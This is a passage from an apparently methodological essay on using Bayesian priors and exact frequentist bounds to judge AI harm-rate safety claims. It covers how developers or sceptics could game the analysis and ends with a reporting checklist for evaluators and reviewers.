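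To apply this to a harm rate, suppose a regulator chooses the running example's sceptical prior, the developer chooses the enthusiastic one, and both tolerances are 5%. After 520 clean prompts, the developer cannot yet make the claim but has good reason to continue, and another 328 clean prompts would be enough. If the first 100 prompts had instead produced four harmful replies, the developer's probability would have fallen below 2%, and the developer would have stopped to fix the model.

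Under this division, an optimistic prior no longer helps the claim to pass. It only makes the developer spend longer testing a model that will probably fail, which gives the developer an incentive to state its real beliefs. That incentive disappears if the model is already on sale during the test, because the developer then profits from every extra week of testing. For AI, the proposal therefore needs a maximum test size and a restriction on release until the claim passes.

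The two rules cannot conflict if the regulator is the more doubtful party and the two tolerances add up to less than 100%. With Beta priors on a harm rate, the regulator is the more doubtful party if its first parameter is at least as large as the developer's and its second is no larger. The priors in the example meet this condition, so the regulator remains more doubtful whatever the data.

Arjas and Gasbarra would also replace the type I error rate with the false discovery probability, which is the probability that a declared success is false. They prove that it stays below $\varepsilon_e$ however often the analysts look at the data. This holds because each declared success has a posterior probability below $\varepsilon_e$ of being false, so the average over all of them is also below $\varepsilon_e$. The guarantee assumes that $\pi_e$ is right. In simulations from another review that they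 discuss, results worsened as the analysis prior moved away from the true spread of treatment effects, and more interim analyses amplified this effect. A regulator who approved an overoptimistic prior would therefore lose the guarantee.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the division of roles works. In their simulations, Arjas and Gasbarra give both parties the same uniform prior, which they admit is unlikely to suit a real trial. With that prior, the simulated trial correctly declared success within 500 patients about 90% of the time if the treatment was better by more than five percentage points. An expert who read an early draft complained that the method's added value was "in no way shown" and asked for comparisons with conventional trials. Arjas and Gasbarra answer, correctly, that simulations cannot settle a disagreement about the foundations of statistics, but simulations could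 show how a self-interested sponsor would choose $\pi_f$ and what happens when the regulator's prior is wrong.

They do offer one practical protection against a prior that is too strong: a required minimum number of patients before either rule takes effect. For a harm rate, a minimum of 500 prompts would stop a developer from declaring success with a Beta(0.1, 199.9) prior before the test begins. The minimum would not make the prior any stricter, though, because the claim already passes under that prior and 500 clean replies would add little support.

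### A sceptic nobody could satisfy

An outsider can abuse the sceptical prior as easily as a developer can abuse the enthusiastic one. A competitor, or a campaigner who opposes any release, could keep the sceptic's mean of 2% but give the prior the weight of 10,000 prompts. The developer would then need about 35,000 clean prompts instead of 848. A prior that gives zero probability to harm rates below 0.5% would be worse, because no evidence could ever change that. Whoever sets such a prior is really deciding to refuse the model and should defend that decision.

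A demand for a very large test can still be fair. The sceptic in the rare-harm example needed about 42,400 clean prompts, mainly because the claim was so strict. Reviewers can separate the effect of the prior from that of the claim by dividing the number of clean prompts the sceptic needs by the number the exact 95% bound needs. For the original sceptic, with a threshold of 0.5%, the ratio is 848 to 598, or 1.4. It is also 1.4 in the rare-harm example, where the threshold is 1 in 10,000. For the sceptic worth 10,000 prompts, it is 58, so almost all of the difficulty comes from the prior.

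Like the developer, whoever sets the sceptical prior should have to state the evidence for it, publish it before the test and say what result would be enough. If the required test is infeasible and the sceptic's evidence is sound, the developer has to make a weaker claim or find another kind of evidence. If the sceptic cannot justify the prior's weight, reviewers should reduce it.

### Whether frequentist reporting is harder to game

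Banning priors and reporting only an exact upper bound would prevent several of these tricks. After 17 clean prompts, the enthusiast is 95% sure that the harm rate is below 0.5%, but the exact 95% upper bound is 16%, and a developer can't lower it by choosing a different prior.

A developer could still move the threshold, choose easy prompts, run ten tests and publish one, treat a non-significant result as proof of safety, or stop testing when the results look favourable. Suppose the developer keeps adding prompts, stops as soon as the exact 95% bound falls below 0.5%, and gives up only at the third harmful reply. A model with a harm rate of exactly 0.5% would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. A frequentist analysis can correct for this if the developer discloses the stopping rule, but readers can't detect it from the published counts.

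Repeated looks also raise the pass rate under the sceptical prior, though this prior is stricter to begin with. Under the same stopping plan, that model would pass 3.8% of the time, up from 1.4% for a single look at 848 prompts. Arjas and Gasbarra are right that the posterior probability does not depend on the stopping plan, but a reader who does not share the prior still has reason to care about the plan, because it changes how often a bad model passes.

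Banning priors would also leave no place in the analysis for earlier evidence. A developer would probably still mention its previous models' good record in the text, without stating how much weight the record deserves or listing the tests it left out. A formal prior at least makes the weight explicit. A frequentist report is harder to game through the analysis than a Bayesian one, but about as easy to game through the choice of tests.

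It makes sense to report both the Bayesian result and the exact frequentist bound. Lee describes a drug trial that succeeds under a Bayesian test but not under a frequentist one, and suggests calculating the Bayesian test's frequentist error rates during planning so that the two tests can be compared. In a safety report, the exact bound can provide a similar check. If a claim passes under a prior but the bound is above the threshold, the claim passes because of the prior, and the developer should have to defend that choice of prior.

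### A reporting checklist

In 2000, Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed BayesWatch, a set of criteria for structured reporting of Bayesian analyses, so that others could reproduce them. The checklist below has the same aim for safety evaluations, and adds signs that a prior favours the developer. Evaluators should complete the first seven rows before the test.

| Evaluators report | Reviewers check |
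|---|---|
| The safety claim, threshold, required probability and default if the result is inconclusive | Do they match the developer's previous reports? What does the developer conclude if there are no data? |
| The unit of counting, the planned number of prompts, the stopping rule and all other planned tests | Could the developer stop early, or publish only the best test? |
| Both priors in full, who chose each one, and the date | Had the developer already run these or similar prompts? |
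| The prior probability of the claim under each prior | Is the enthusiast's already close to the required probability? |
| Each prior's effective sample size, next to the size of the new test | Does the evidence justify that weight? |
| The number of clean prompts that would satisfy each reader, and the number the exact bound needs | Is the sceptic too easy to satisfy, or impossible? |
| Every earlier test considered, its counts, its discount, and the reason for any exclusion | Would the same reason exclude a favourable test? Has an earlier analysis already used these data? |
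| The number of harmful replies and trials, missing results, and how strongly the trials are related | Do the totals match the plan? Did anyone count missing results as harmless? |
| How the graders scored the replies, with their error rates | Can an outsider regrade a sample? |
| The posterior probability of the claim under both priors and a reference prior, with the exact upper bound | Does the claim pass only because of the prior? |
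| The result of the planned check for prior-data conflict | Did the developer drop or change a prior afterwards? |
| Every departure from the plan, every redaction, and who could veto the report | Which conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see? |
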